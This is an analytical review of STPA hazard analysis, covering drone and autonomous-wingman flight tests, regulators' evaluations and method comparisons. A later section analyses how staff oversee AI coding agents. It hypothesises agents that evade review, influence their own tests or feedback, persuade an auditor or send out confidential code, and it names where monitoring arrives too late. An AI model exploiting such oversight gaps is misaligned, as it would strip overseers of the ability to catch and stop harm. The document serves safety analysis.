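McCafferty and Bumgardner needed about 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they were comfortable with STPA. They report that the analysis took "significantly more" time than a traditional one but do not give a total. They believe STPA is likely to identify more risks and produce better remedies, but they do not provide a count of what each method found.

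They also found it hard to identify specific hardware and software failures, partly because they considered only scenarios in which a controller gives an unsafe command or fails to give a necessary one. A jammed flap or a dead motor would mostly appear in the scenarios they left out, in which a correct command has no effect. Partway through, they realised that STPA could cover component failures too, but another team had already analysed these, and repeating the work would have taken a lot of time.

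That decision was reasonable for a project with a small budget, but it makes the study a poor test of whether STPA can find hardware failures. The study does suggest that a team using STPA in this abbreviated form should keep its component analysis.

The team also took a shortcut that is harder to defend. They removed a UCA in which the operator puts the manoeuvre program in control without having switched it on, reasoning that this would require mistakes in both the startup and the handover, poor communication and an operator with hands off the controls. But safeguards are not a reason to remove a UCA in STPA, and a rushed crew could easily make several of these mistakes at once. McCafferty and Bumgardner themselves praise STPA for discouraging the argument that "the operator would never do that".

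STPA also could not show whether the designers had chosen the right batteries. The hazard "aircraft performance is limited" led the team to a useful discussion of battery capacity, but someone still had to calculate how much power the flight would need.

### One flight test planned twice

Montes provides the numbers that the Dutch study lacks. Students at the Air Force's test pilot school were planning to test an autonomous wingman that would fly in formation with a crewed aircraft. For safety, the wingman carried two pilots. An evaluator pilot switched the autonomous software on and off, and a safety pilot could take over instantly by touching the controls. The students wrote a traditional safety plan. Montes used STPA to write a second plan for the same test, and did not read the students' safety measures until it was complete.

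| | Students' traditional plan | Montes's STPA plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 10 hours | About 60 hours |
| Hazards | 1 | 4 |
| Causes or UCAs | 3 causes | 392 UCAs |
| Precautions before and during the flight | 13 | 46 |
| Actions if a hazard occurs | 1 | 8 |

The students listed one hazard, a mid-air collision, which in STPA would be an accident. Their one corrective action, to "execute appropriate emergency procedures", would therefore come only after the aircraft had collided. Montes defined the corresponding hazard as the aircraft coming too close together, so the plan could include steps to prevent a collision, such as switching off the software and turning away. Montes also reviewed several hundred old worksheets at Edwards and found that only 40% of the listed hazards were hazards in the STPA sense.

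Of Montes's 46 precautions, 28 were new. The evaluator pilot entered the height difference between the two aircraft on a panel that needed one more digit than similar panels, so a pilot could easily leave off the final zero and reduce a 600-foot gap to 60 feet. One new precaution was to read the number aloud. Another was to confirm requests by radio, because the lead pilot could send the wingman a request by pressing a button but received no confirmation that the wingman had accepted it.

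The STPA plan also lacked a minimum height above the ground. The students required the aircraft to stay at least 5,000 feet above the ground because some routes passed near mountains, but Montes set altitude limits only relative to sea level. At a 2023 workshop, recorded in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *2023 FTSW Tutorial Part Three* (2023), an audience member asked whether there were any case studies in which STPA had missed something. The instructor replied that there were studies in which it caught more than traditional analysis. Montes's thesis contains examples of both.

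It is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the method, because Montes spent six times as long as the students. If the students had brainstormed for another 50 hours, they would surely have found some of the 28 precautions too. Montes estimates that a knowledgeable team with better tools could do the STPA in about 40 hours, still four times as long as the students took. On the other hand, Montes knew the aircraft less well than the students did, which probably made the STPA plan worse.

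A team deciding whether to use STPA may care most about what it yields for the extra effort. An extra week of one person's work produced 28 more precautions, at least one of which dealt with a plausible way for two jets to come within 60 feet of each other.

### Eight testers compare the plans

Montes then asked flight testers at Edwards to compare the two plans. Twelve attended an introduction and eight completed the survey, including three of the students who had written the traditional plan. When asked to choose between the plans, six of the eight found the STPA plan easier to understand, seven found it more informative, and seven thought it would be easier to put into practice.

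Montes reports the last two results as statistically significant, using a chi-square test, which is unreliable for such a small group. If each tester had chosen by tossing a coin, the exact probability that at least seven of the eight would choose the same plan is 2 × (8 + 1) ÷ 2⁸, or about 7%, just above the usual threshold of 5%. The testers also knew that Montes had written the STPA plan, and they had just spent an hour hearing Montes explain the method.

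The testers' comments are more useful than the percentages. They liked being able to trace a precaution to the hazard it addressed. They disliked the time STPA took and the amount of material to navigate, and one warned that either method could put too many restrictions on a test before anyone understood the system. More experienced testers had greater doubts about putting STPA into practice. One of them would have stayed with the traditional method because it was faster, but still wanted access to the information in the STPA plan.

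### Small drones at Edwards

The wingman's safety plan covered one test, whereas *Systems-theoretic process analysis of small unmanned aerial system use* (Folse, 2017), also supervised by Leveson, analysed how Edwards tests small drones in general, including pre-flight safety reviews. Folse found 74 UCAs and made 141 recommendations. Comparing these with the base's existing rules left nine action items.

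Nine out of 141 is probably the most useful number in the thesis, even though it may look like a poor return, because a base commander can act on nine items. Making the comparison also gives some credit to the people who wrote the existing rules without STPA. A team that reports only its 141 recommendations makes its method look more productive than it was.

Even small diagrams can produce many loss scenarios. The instructor at the 2023 workshop had produced about 300, with remedies, from a drone control structure of roughly seven elements. The workshop's advice was to keep the group to 10 or 12 people at most. They can work through the analysis together in a week, or agree on the diagram and then work separately on the parts they know best.

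### Turning scenarios into test points

Nearly all of these results are precautions that keep the crew out of a dangerous situation or specify what to do in one. A test point instead deliberately creates part of such a situation, under controlled conditions, to find out how the aircraft or crew will respond.

Only the Dutch team describes its analysis as a source of new test points, and it does not report how many of them it flew. The XQ-58A analysis showed that the squadron needed to test the automatic cut-off but could not do so safely. Montes took the manoeuvres from the students' technical plan and added precautions. Montes also found problems that would matter after the test, such as the missing confirmation for the lead pilot, and recommended reporting them to the designers. Folse's nine items concern how the base runs its tests.

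Getting test points from the same scenarios would take little extra work. In the table below, the precautions come from the Dutch team and Montes, but the test points are invented.

| Scenario | Precaution | Possible test point |
|---|---|---|
| The manoeuvre program fails and the operator does not notice | A colleague watches the control mode | At a safe height, switch the program off without warning and time how long the operator takes to respond |
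| Somebody moves the throttle while the program is flying, and the engines surge when the operator takes over | The crew keeps clear of the throttle | In the simulator, return control with the throttle in the wrong position and measure the change in speed |
| The evaluator pilot leaves off the last digit of the height difference | The pilot reads the number aloud | On the ground, enter 60 feet instead of 600 and see whether either pilot notices |

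Each test point needs a failure criterion, which the scenario can help to define. For example, if the model aircraft can fly for only four seconds without input before it leaves its permitted airspace, the operator has to respond within four seconds. A tone that produces an average response of three seconds is then inadequate if one operator in five takes six seconds.

Montes points out that a team testing a safeguard may have to create the hazard deliberately. For example, pilots may put an aircraft into unstable flight to see whether an emergency command can recover it. The team cannot rely on the safeguard being tested to protect the crew, so it needs a different one.

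Some scenarios are too dangerous to create in the air and too complicated to simulate. The Dutch aircraft carried an emergency parachute, and one unsafe control action was the crew deploying it while the operator could still recover the aircraft. The simulator was unsuitable for testing this because it did not model out-of-control flight correctly. The team recommended that operators use it to practise the control movements and ignore how the simulated aircraft responded.

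## Company staff overseeing AI coding agents

The remote pilot of the XQ-58A could disable the neural network at any moment, but might not know when to disable it. Staff at AI companies face a similar problem. Their engineers give tasks in plain language to coding agents, AI systems that write code and run commands on the company's computers, sometimes for a whole day. Monitoring software checks what the agents have done, people look at a small share of the cases, and someone can stop an agent that is causing harm.

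*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses how staff oversee AI coding agents at a hypothetical developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt AI's changes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm.

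They built the imaginary company from public documents, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the California law SB 53. They assume it already has sensible safeguards, such as access controls, monitoring and human code review, and look for what could still go wrong. STPA is the second of their three methods.

### Checking a concept of operations

The first method is System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming developed in an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015). It starts from a concept of operations, a prose description of how people will run a system that nobody has designed yet. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) argued that STPA was more useful once a team had more design detail. The later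 STPA handbook is more optimistic about starting early, but a team still needs a control structure, and STECA provides a way to derive one from the concept of operations.

Analysts go through the document passage by passage. They note what each passage is about, whether that thing acts as a controller, actuator, controlled process or sensor, and what it does in that role. They join the results into control loops and the loops into a control structure, and then check three things:

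- **Responsibilities.** Somebody must be responsible for preventing each hazard, and no other goal may conflict with that responsibility.
- **Complete loops.** Each controller needs a goal, a way to act and feedback.
- **Coordination.** Controllers that affect the same process must not send it conflicting commands or rely on inconsistent models of it.

Fleming and Leveson's example is a US plan for aircraft to follow precomputed paths through space and time. The plan made air traffic controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart and for keeping each one on its path. These goals conflict if another aircraft is in the way. Fleming and Leveson therefore required separation to take priority in every procedure, algorithm and display. An earlier hazard analysis of the same plan had listed one cause simply as "Human error", which is too vague to help anyone design a display.

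### Actions without an owner

AI developers don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources. They then listed 21 control relationships in a table, each with a controller, an action, a controlled process and feedback, and wrote "absent" for anything the sources didn't cover. This produced about 50 questions about missing, inadequate or inconsistent controls.

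The sources describe everyday monitoring and code review in some detail, but say much less about who sets the rules. Four actions have no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and summarising it every quarter;
- pausing or restricting a model, or moving its work elsewhere, if confidence in it drops;
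- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California law requires the risk summaries and the incident reports, so a real company may well have people preparing both. Carlucci and colleagues accept that a company may have assigned people to this work without naming them publicly.

The sources also describe four safeguards that enforce rules, including limits on which commands an agent may run, but they don't say who writes those rules. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, and nobody in the table is responsible for noticing when many small exceptions have together given the agents far more freedom than anyone intended.

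The third pattern concerns authority. A senior safety officer may allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but Carlucci and colleagues find no named controller with the matching authority to narrow deployment. Their table partly contradicts this, because it also lets the officer "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when deciding on scaling. This leaves a smaller gap, in that nobody is named to pull back a model already in use when confidence in it drops. That is probably the worst command to leave unassigned, since people will need it quickly.

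The table also lists no feedback for any of the safety officer's decisions. A company could fix much of this with one paragraph in its framework naming the person who can withdraw a model, the reports that person receives, and a deputy for nights and weekends.

In Fleming's air traffic example, the system exists only as a concept, so an absent controller often means that nobody has decided yet who will do the job. AI companies already use coding agents, so an absent controller may mean that nobody does the job, or only that the company hasn't published who does it. The company would need to add a responsibility in the first case and clarify its document in the second.

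Carlucci and colleagues designed a second pass to help tell these apart. They compare each requirement with research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts, then mark it as evidenced, violated or unknown. They treat each "unknown" as something for companies to disclose. But they don't publish a tally of the verdicts, so readers can't tell how many of the roughly 50 items are problems in practice.

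### An order to stop that comes too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues reduce the company to three controllers, with its codebase at the bottom of the diagram.

| Controller | Control actions |
|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | Stop an agent; replace its output with that of a trusted model |
| Software engineer | Stop an agent; give it instructions by chat; change its permissions |
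| Coding agent | Write code; run commands |

They name six losses but concentrate on two: the loss of intellectual property, and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. Their eight hazards are:

1. The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
2. Its output enters the codebase without an effective independent check.
3. Automated filters alone determine which monitoring data people see.
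4. The safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy.
5. The agent receives a task beyond what the company has validated it for.
6. The agent works faster than the company can detect and stop a problem.
7. The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it.
8. The company cannot safely shut the system down or undo its changes.

The seven control actions lead to 22 unsafe control actions (UCAs). Carlucci and colleagues focus most closely on the UCA in which oversight staff stop an agent too late, after it has produced harmful output.

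The analysis highlights two reasons an order to stop the agent may come too late. Staff may correctly see that they need to stop it, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. Or the warning may be delayed, queued or lost before it reaches them. The full list of scenarios adds that routine data may bury the warning, and that other automated systems may already have picked up the harmful output. A faster order would not solve this last problem, because the company would also have to find and reverse whatever those systems had done.

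According to the public sources, human review happens about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. That delay doesn't include the interaction itself. Suppose an agent makes a harmful change ten minutes into an eight-hour session, and monitoring starts only when the session is over. A person would first see the change 8 hours and 20 minutes after the agent made it, too late to stop the session. Cutting the review delay to 15 minutes would only reduce this to 8 hours and 5 minutes.

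If the agent works faster than the oversight, one of the team's constraints requires the system to slow the agent down or hold back its output until the oversight catches up. This is more useful here than the constraint above it, which compares a time with a speed by requiring the delay in oversight to be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity". A testable version would bar any change from the shared codebase until monitoring has reported on the session that produced it. This would slow down ordinary work, so the company would have to decide which changes justify the wait.

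The links between UCAs and hazards should also be rechecked. Carlucci and colleagues link the late order to hazards 1, 2 and 4, but not to hazard 6, which describes almost the same problem. A manager who looks up hazard 6 when deciding whether to pay for faster monitoring could miss the best reason to do so.

A bigger omission is that the seven control actions don't include approving a code change, although hazard 2 is about checking the agent's output and the STECA table includes human review. Adding this action would take little work. A reviewer could approve a harmful change, delay an urgent security fix, or approve a change before the monitoring report arrives. As with the drone plans, approval deserves its own analysis because it is the supervisor's regular chance to prevent harm instead of responding to it.

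### When staff know but do not act

Mylius (2025) had already described a similar late shutdown in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, which analyses an AI research agent that might send a company's confidential code to outsiders. The paper's control structure is more detailed, with separate monitors, a human auditor and a team responsible for the safeguards.

In Mylius's scenario, the safeguards team detects an attempt to send data out but delays shutting the agent down because the company wants to finish an important research job. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough, and security staff lack the authority to overrule the research leaders. A faster alert wouldn't help, since the people who could act on it already know about the attempt. The company would have to decide beforehand who can order a shutdown over the research leaders' objections. Carlucci and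 colleagues later found that this kind of authority had no named owner.

Carlucci and colleagues had read Mylius's paper and thank Mylius for comments, so the agreement between the two analyses isn't independent confirmation. It does show that the same supervisory problem can appear in a diagram with three controllers and in a much fuller one. The fuller diagram makes it easier to see which team has to act, but it takes more information to draw.

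Mylius does not always follow the rules of STPA. One of the four unsafe control actions chosen for closer study is that a command to reset the agent's memory has no effect. If the command was correct, this is a loss scenario in which a safe command fails, not an unsafe control action. The remedy is still sensible, because the software that sends the command needs a way to verify that the reset worked.

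Mylius also connects STPA to AI companies' existing safety frameworks, which mostly commit a company to certain protections once its models reach certain capabilities. A company could use loss scenarios to check whether those protections would work in practice and to write its emergency procedures. It could also check the scenarios against its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The late shutdown scenario would be a good test, because a written shutdown procedure can look complete without specifying who decides when people disagree about using it.

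### Safeguards that weaken together

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), helps analysts study how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause an accident. The analysts list activities instead of controllers and describe each one by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. Two activities are coupled if one uses the other's output. They then consider what would happen if several activities were barely acceptable at the same time.

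Carlucci and colleagues model four main activities: developing software with the agent, generating the code, integrating it into the codebase and monitoring the agent. Two other activities are providing the infrastructure and setting the policies. The policies affect all four main activities, which leads to the first of four patterns.

**Gradual drift.** Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review more changes in the same number of hours. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards. Suppose that three independent checks each miss one harmful change in ten, so that one in 1,000 gets past all of them. If each check comes to miss two in ten, eight in 1,000 get through. Someone looking at a single check would see it become twice as bad, while the whole system had become eight times as bad. (These numbers are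 invented, and real checks may well miss the same things, which would be worse.)

The company might upgrade the agent but keep using monitoring calibrated for the previous model. This change is sudden, so a team that watches only for slow trends could miss it.

**The agent's work becomes the standard.** Over months, the agent writes more and more of the tests and documentation that staff use to judge what is normal. If its work has a consistent bias, that bias can enter the tests that should catch it.

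The agent submits its code with an explanation, and the reviewer tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Giving the reviewer more time may not help. The company could show some reviewers the code before the explanation and compare what they find with what other reviewers find.

Researchers knew about the second pattern before these agents became common in STPA studies. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapted STPA to a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin system and image generators that artists use for storyboards. It added loss scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system can do before its safeguards are adjusted.

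They also found that an AI system's place in the control structure can change without any change to its code. The infection warning advises doctors, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the system in effect controls part of their work. None of the three systems was an agent, but the point still applies to a reviewer who has formal authority to reject an agent's code, has 50 other changes waiting, and has never seen a colleague reject one.

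STPA captures some gradual drift. The team's STPA scenarios include staff who trust the agent too much after a run of good results, and staff who stop responding to warnings after many false alarms. FRAM showed more clearly how the same pressures could weaken several safeguards at once.

The patterns remain hypotheses, because FRAM should start from observations of how people work and Carlucci and colleagues had only published descriptions to use. They discarded two other patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was about ordinary software quality. This makes the remaining four a little more credible. They recommend that companies measure, for example, the time from an alert to an intervention, the number of changes per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions. A company could publish summaries and give an outside auditor the full figures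 in confidence.

### If the agent acts strategically

An advanced AI agent might try to avoid review, which a drone planner doesn't do even when it replaces its plans too quickly for the operator. FRAM assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it is poorly suited to analysing an agent that deliberately works around its supervisors. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this, and none of their four patterns depends on such an agent.

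STPA carries over better, at least up to the step of identifying unsafe control actions (UCAs), because a late order to stop is dangerous whether the agent is confused or deceptive. The XQ-58A testers relied on the same reasoning when they treated the neural network as a black box. Mylius also starts by assuming that the agent's trustworthiness is unknown, and includes a scenario in which the agent persuades the human auditor to accept work that the auditor would otherwise find suspicious.

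Finding the causes is harder. With ordinary software, a team might reasonably accept a gap that matters only in a rare combination of circumstances. A strategic agent might look for that gap, so the rarity of those circumstances would offer much less protection. The agent might also influence the feedback its supervisors receive. Adding feedback, the usual remedy in STPA, then helps only if some of it comes from a source the agent cannot change. Analysts can check each feedback arrow in the diagram for this before the system is built.

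*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, including Fillingham, 2025) offers prompts for finding causes in a simple control loop. It doesn't attempt to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend, and it leaves systems with several agents, or with AI that modifies its own training, to later work. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether their framework could apply to artificial general intelligence.

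A company can partly fill this gap with testers who simulate attacks. The hypothetical company already runs exercises in which it instructs an agent to sabotage a code change and checks whether the monitors notice. Testers could use the STPA scenarios to decide where to attack, and a successful attack that nobody had listed would show the analysts what they had missed.

### Scenarios drafted by a language model

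Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to draft about 250 loss scenarios, roughly 11 for each UCA. They checked the scenarios, found them too detailed to be useful, and had a separate instance of the model sort them into 35 general types. A language model also helped with the STECA and FRAM analyses. They warn that using a language model can skew which scenarios people consider, and that the lists contain only candidates and may be incomplete.

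Mylius considers this kind of help an advantage of STPA, because the method divides the work into small tasks that a person can check. But rejecting a bad scenario on a list is easier than noticing that a good one is missing. The analysts are in much the same position as a code reviewer who starts from the agent's explanation. If the model drafting the scenarios has the same blind spots as the agent under analysis, the problem also starts to resemble hazard 7. A team could check for this by having people write their own scenarios for a few UCAs before they see the model's, then counting how many are missing from the model's list.

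The results also depend on the analysts' choices, as in any STPA. Carlucci and colleagues used 15 controllers in their STECA table and three in their STPA, and they dropped approval of code changes from the list of commands between the two. They expect that other analysts would draw a different structure. They also don't rank their findings, because they can't tell from public documents how often alerts arrive late or how carefully people review code.

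Mylius proposes a pilot in which one or two people analyse a single threat using real company information, compare the results with the company's known risks, and track the cost. To test whether an order to stop the agent would come too late, the company could also run a drill, sending one staged alert on a weekday afternoon and another on a Sunday night, and timing how long it takes someone to stop the agent.

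## How STPA compares with other hazard analyses

Finding out whether STPA is better than other hazard analyses requires trying several methods on the same system. Ideally, separate teams would do the analyses without knowing what later went wrong with the system, and people with no stake in any method would judge the results. Each of the studies below meets some of these conditions.

### What aviation regulators found

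*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports on a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The project involved about 20 specialists from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators, and the UN's aviation agency, ICAO. More than 80% of them had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

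Before anyone reviewed STPA, early participants wrote down the questions it would have to answer. The group then took a short course and applied STPA to real aircraft systems that had already passed the standard assessments. A separate team collected records of problems those systems had had in service. Participants saw these records only after finishing their analyses, and then compared their findings with the records and the standard assessments.

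*Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) describes three serious flaws that the STPA evaluations found and earlier assessments had missed. Each could make software shut down both engines. One required two failures whose combined effect was counter-intuitive, and another required a single failure that affected several programs. The third could occur without any failure, because three systems interacted badly if a pilot moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions. Aircraft with these systems were already in service.

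At the end, the participants answered their original questions. More than two-thirds said yes to every one, including these:

| Question | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does STPA offer a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about people? | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Does it add something for future technology, such as autonomy and air taxis? | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| Should it be part of safety assessment? | 87% | 0% | 13% |
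| Will it be? | 75% | 12% | 13% |
| Would it catch the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice? | 69% | 6% | 25% |

The flaws the participants found are better evidence than the survey. The survey questions are worded in a way that encourages yes answers, and none covers how long STPA took or what it missed. The specialists gave their own opinions rather than their agencies' positions, and nobody applied STPA to a full certification project. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and Van Houdt was one of the project's two FAA sponsors, so neither was neutral. Their report also doesn't give the number of flaws the participants found, known flaws they missed, or findings that turned out to be harmless.

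About 70 other FAA staff gave similarly favourable answers after three internal classes, although one was "not sure how an oversight org would use" STPA directly.

### The 737 MAX question

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS acted on a false sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots did not respond as Boeing's safety assessment had assumed.

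Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, uses MCAS to illustrate a weakness in the standard approach. Analysts may combine the probability of a failure with that of an operational event, such as the aircraft leaving its normal range of flight, but they have to check that the two are independent. An unwanted MCAS command can itself push the aircraft out of that range, so multiplying the two probabilities would make the combination look much rarer than it is, as with the Mars lander's three touchdown sensors.

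STPA might well have prompted someone to ask about this, since it requires analysts to consider what happens when the program gives its command in the wrong context. The survey only weakly supports that view. Its percentages fit a group of 16 people, of whom 11 said yes, one said no and four did not answer. If one of the 11 had left the question blank, the share saying yes would have fallen below two-thirds. But 11 of the 12 who answered agreed, and many of the blanks are probably due to the discussion of the accidents running over time, with some participants missing part of it.

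Hindsight is a bigger problem, because all the participants knew what had gone wrong. Thomas and Van Houdt mention that regulators and industry groups had used STPA to find weaknesses in the aircraft, in some cases before they received the accident investigators' findings. That would be better evidence, but the report gives no details, and even those groups knew that the aircraft had crashed.

### Software that shut down both engines

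The engine thrust-control case is more convincing because an analysis came years before the incidents. The software protects an aircraft from an engine stuck at high thrust. If the crew abandon a takeoff and pull the thrust levers back, but one engine stays at high thrust, the aircraft could run off the runway, so the software shuts that engine down.

The same command is dangerous in flight, so one unsafe control action (UCA) is the software shutting down an engine while the aircraft is airborne. The software would do this if its process model indicated that the aircraft was on the ground and the engine was stuck. It infers that an engine is stuck when actual thrust is high and commanded thrust is low. The analysts therefore ask how both readings could be correct when nothing has failed.

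One plausible answer is that a jet engine takes time to slow down. If a pilot pulls the lever back quickly, the command drops at once while the thrust is still high. Pilots usually move both levers together, so both engines could look stuck at the same moment. A second engine offers no protection because the software would make the same error for both. Just after landing, the software would even be correct to classify the aircraft as on the ground.

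Thomas and Van Houdt describe work, presented in 2014, in which Rolls-Royce tried STPA on a system of this kind. The engineers had already completed the standard safety assessment, independent reviews and two years of flight testing. With STPA, they found a catastrophic scenario involving the engine, its controls, the sensors and the environment. The design did not comply with the rules on single failures, and the engineers had to change it. They also found 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to several more late changes.

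Manufacturers developed, and the FAA approved, systems with the same purpose for other aircraft without using STPA. In 2016, one of these systems shut down both engines of an aircraft. The incident caused only delays, and nobody changed the design or the procedures. In 2018, the same thing happened on another aircraft, which landed safely but was stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines. Maintenance staff found no failed component. The investigation led to a safety bulletin, new procedures, new requirements and a software change.

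According to Thomas and Van Houdt, both incidents happened exactly as the earlier STPA had predicted, and the eventual changes matched its recommendations. Thomas made this comparison, and their account doesn't list the 30 causes, so readers can't check how close the match was or how many predicted problems never occurred. Still, Rolls-Royce's engineers changed their design because of the findings, which is better evidence that the problems were real than a survey or a count of scenarios would be.

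The case is less useful as evidence about early design because Rolls-Royce used STPA very late. Before the software was written, an analyst could still have asked what would make a healthy engine look stuck, but would have needed engine specialists to answer.

### A helicopter's warning system

Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016), in *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, compared STPA with a traditional safety assessment that others had carried out independently. The system was the set of warnings, cautions and advisories on the UH-60MU, a version of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter. They analysed only the warnings connected with electrical power and flight control, and found 126 UCAs, 68 of which concerned commands from the crew to the cockpit equipment.

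They report that STPA found every hazard the traditional assessment had listed for these two subsystems, as well as others. For example, if one of the two main generators fails, the heaters that keep ice off the rotor blades need power from a small auxiliary engine. The traditional assessment recorded that wear (chafing) could keep this engine from starting.

STPA added a scenario in which the auxiliary engine works perfectly. While there is no ice, the crew see and acknowledge a caution that a generator has failed. Later they fly into icing conditions and need the extra power, but they have already dealt with the caution and do not think to start the engine. They would need a reminder when the ice appears, because a more reliable engine would not help them.

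In another scenario, a helicopter was running on batteries alone. The manual told the crew to disconnect unnecessary equipment, but not which equipment used the most power. Abrecht and colleagues suggested ranking the equipment in the manual, showing how long the batteries would last, or having the helicopter switch off unused equipment automatically.

These findings are sensible, and an engineer can judge them without trusting the people who made them. The comparison between the two analyses is less rigorous. Abrecht and colleagues say they could not compare the analyses one to one because the levels of detail differed. They give no total for the additional hazards and do not report asking the helicopter's designers which ones were new to them. Leveson was a co-author.

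The traditional assessment also had to cover the whole helicopter and rate each failure by severity and probability, while the STPA team could concentrate on two subsystems. A traditional team with the same freedom might have found the forgotten caution too, although a team that starts from failures has little reason to consider a crew forgetting to start a working engine.

### A blind test on a cooling system

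Thomas presented the best-designed comparison in 2020. Teams of professionals applied STPA, fault trees or FMEA to the same cooling system, including its automation and operators. None of the teams knew about the incidents that had occurred after the system went into operation. The study appears to be the one that supporters of STPA often cite, which EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, ran on a nuclear plant's cooling system.

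Thomas and Van Houdt report in their summary that only STPA identified the design flaws behind the incidents. The automation behaved unsafely in certain conditions, the operators did things nobody had anticipated, and their procedures were flawed. The designers had also made undocumented assumptions about the operators and the environment.

Testing the methods against real incidents avoids the problem of counting scenarios, because a team either finds the flaw or doesn't. But the summary doesn't give the number of teams that used each method, how long they worked or how many false alarms they raised. If only one team used each method, the STPA team might have been more skilled.

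Tests of this kind are also biased. Engineers normally analyse a system with fault trees and FMEA before it enters service, and they fix what they find. The incidents that still happen mostly come from flaws that those methods missed or that the engineers failed to fix. Suppose the traditional methods find 90 of a system's 100 serious flaws, and engineers fix all 90. A later study based on the system's incidents would use only the remaining ten, and the traditional methods would look useless.

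The cooling-system study partly corrects for this, because new teams reapplied the traditional methods and still missed the flaws. The engine case and the FAA project don't, since both compare STPA with assessments that had already failed to prevent the incidents. A fair test in the other direction would take systems designed with STPA, wait for incidents, and check whether a team using fault trees could have predicted them.

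### When FMEA did about as well

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) reached a less favourable result for STPA in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. The system they analysed warns a driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. They had no part in developing STPA, and Swedish and Austrian public agencies funded their work.

In a comparison by Sulaman and colleagues, one researcher analysed the system with STPA and found 22 hazards. A second, who had not reviewed those results, then used FMEA and found 21. Both worked from the same documents, and they roughly estimated that they had taken about the same time. Thirteen hazards appeared in both analyses, nine only in the STPA analysis and eight only in the FMEA analysis.

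Their detailed list gives slightly different figures. It matches 13 FMEA hazards to only 11 STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards were broader and each covered two from FMEA. That leaves 11 hazards unique to STPA, and 30 different ones in all. The percentages that they give for each type of hazard also fit 11, and convert to these numbers:

| Type of hazard | Only STPA (11) | Only FMEA (8) | Both (11) |
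|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sulaman and colleagues conclude that STPA and FMEA complement each other. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for messages that arrive late or not at all, while FMEA gave each hazard a risk score that a team could use to set priorities. FMEA can clearly find software problems too, although some advocates of STPA had said it couldn't.

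Deciding which hazards match is partly a matter of judgement. For example, a failure to activate the manual brake is listed as unique to FMEA, but the STPA list includes a broken connection between the brake pedal and the brakes, which another reader might count as the same problem.

The study provides little evidence about human supervision, because neither method found any human errors. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves too little human input. In their STPA, they also treat the driver's braking as a signal that resets the system. They look for causes such as a failed pedal sensor, but don't consider why a driver might ignore the warning or wait for the car to brake. They even rate a missing warning as negligible because the automatic brakes should still work, although a worst-case analysis shouldn't assume that a safeguard will work.

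Only one analyst applied each method, so the analysts themselves may also have affected the result more than the methods did. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industrial experience, and the STPA analyst had about five years of research experience. The result could mean that FMEA is as good as STPA on a fairly simple car system, or that STPA let a less experienced analyst do as well as a more experienced one.

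### Does starting early save money?

Writers on STPA often repeat an estimate that engineers make 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions during early concept work. They usually credit it to Frola and Miller's 1984 report on aircraft safety, which long predates STPA and was written when aircraft contained far less software.

Even if the figure is right, it measures decisions, not money. The saving from an early analysis depends on how many of those decisions are wrong, how many of the mistakes the analysis reveals, and how much more it would cost to correct them later. In an invented example, a concept contains four serious mistakes, each of which would take 500 extra hours to fix after the design is complete. If a 600-hour analysis reveals two of them, it saves 1,000 hours, for a net saving of 400. If it reveals only one, the project loses 100 hours, though the analysis may still have prevented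 an accident.

In the lecture *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, Leveson describes the systems approach as "orders of magnitude less expensive". Taken literally, this means a saving of at least a hundredfold, far more than any of the comparisons here shows.

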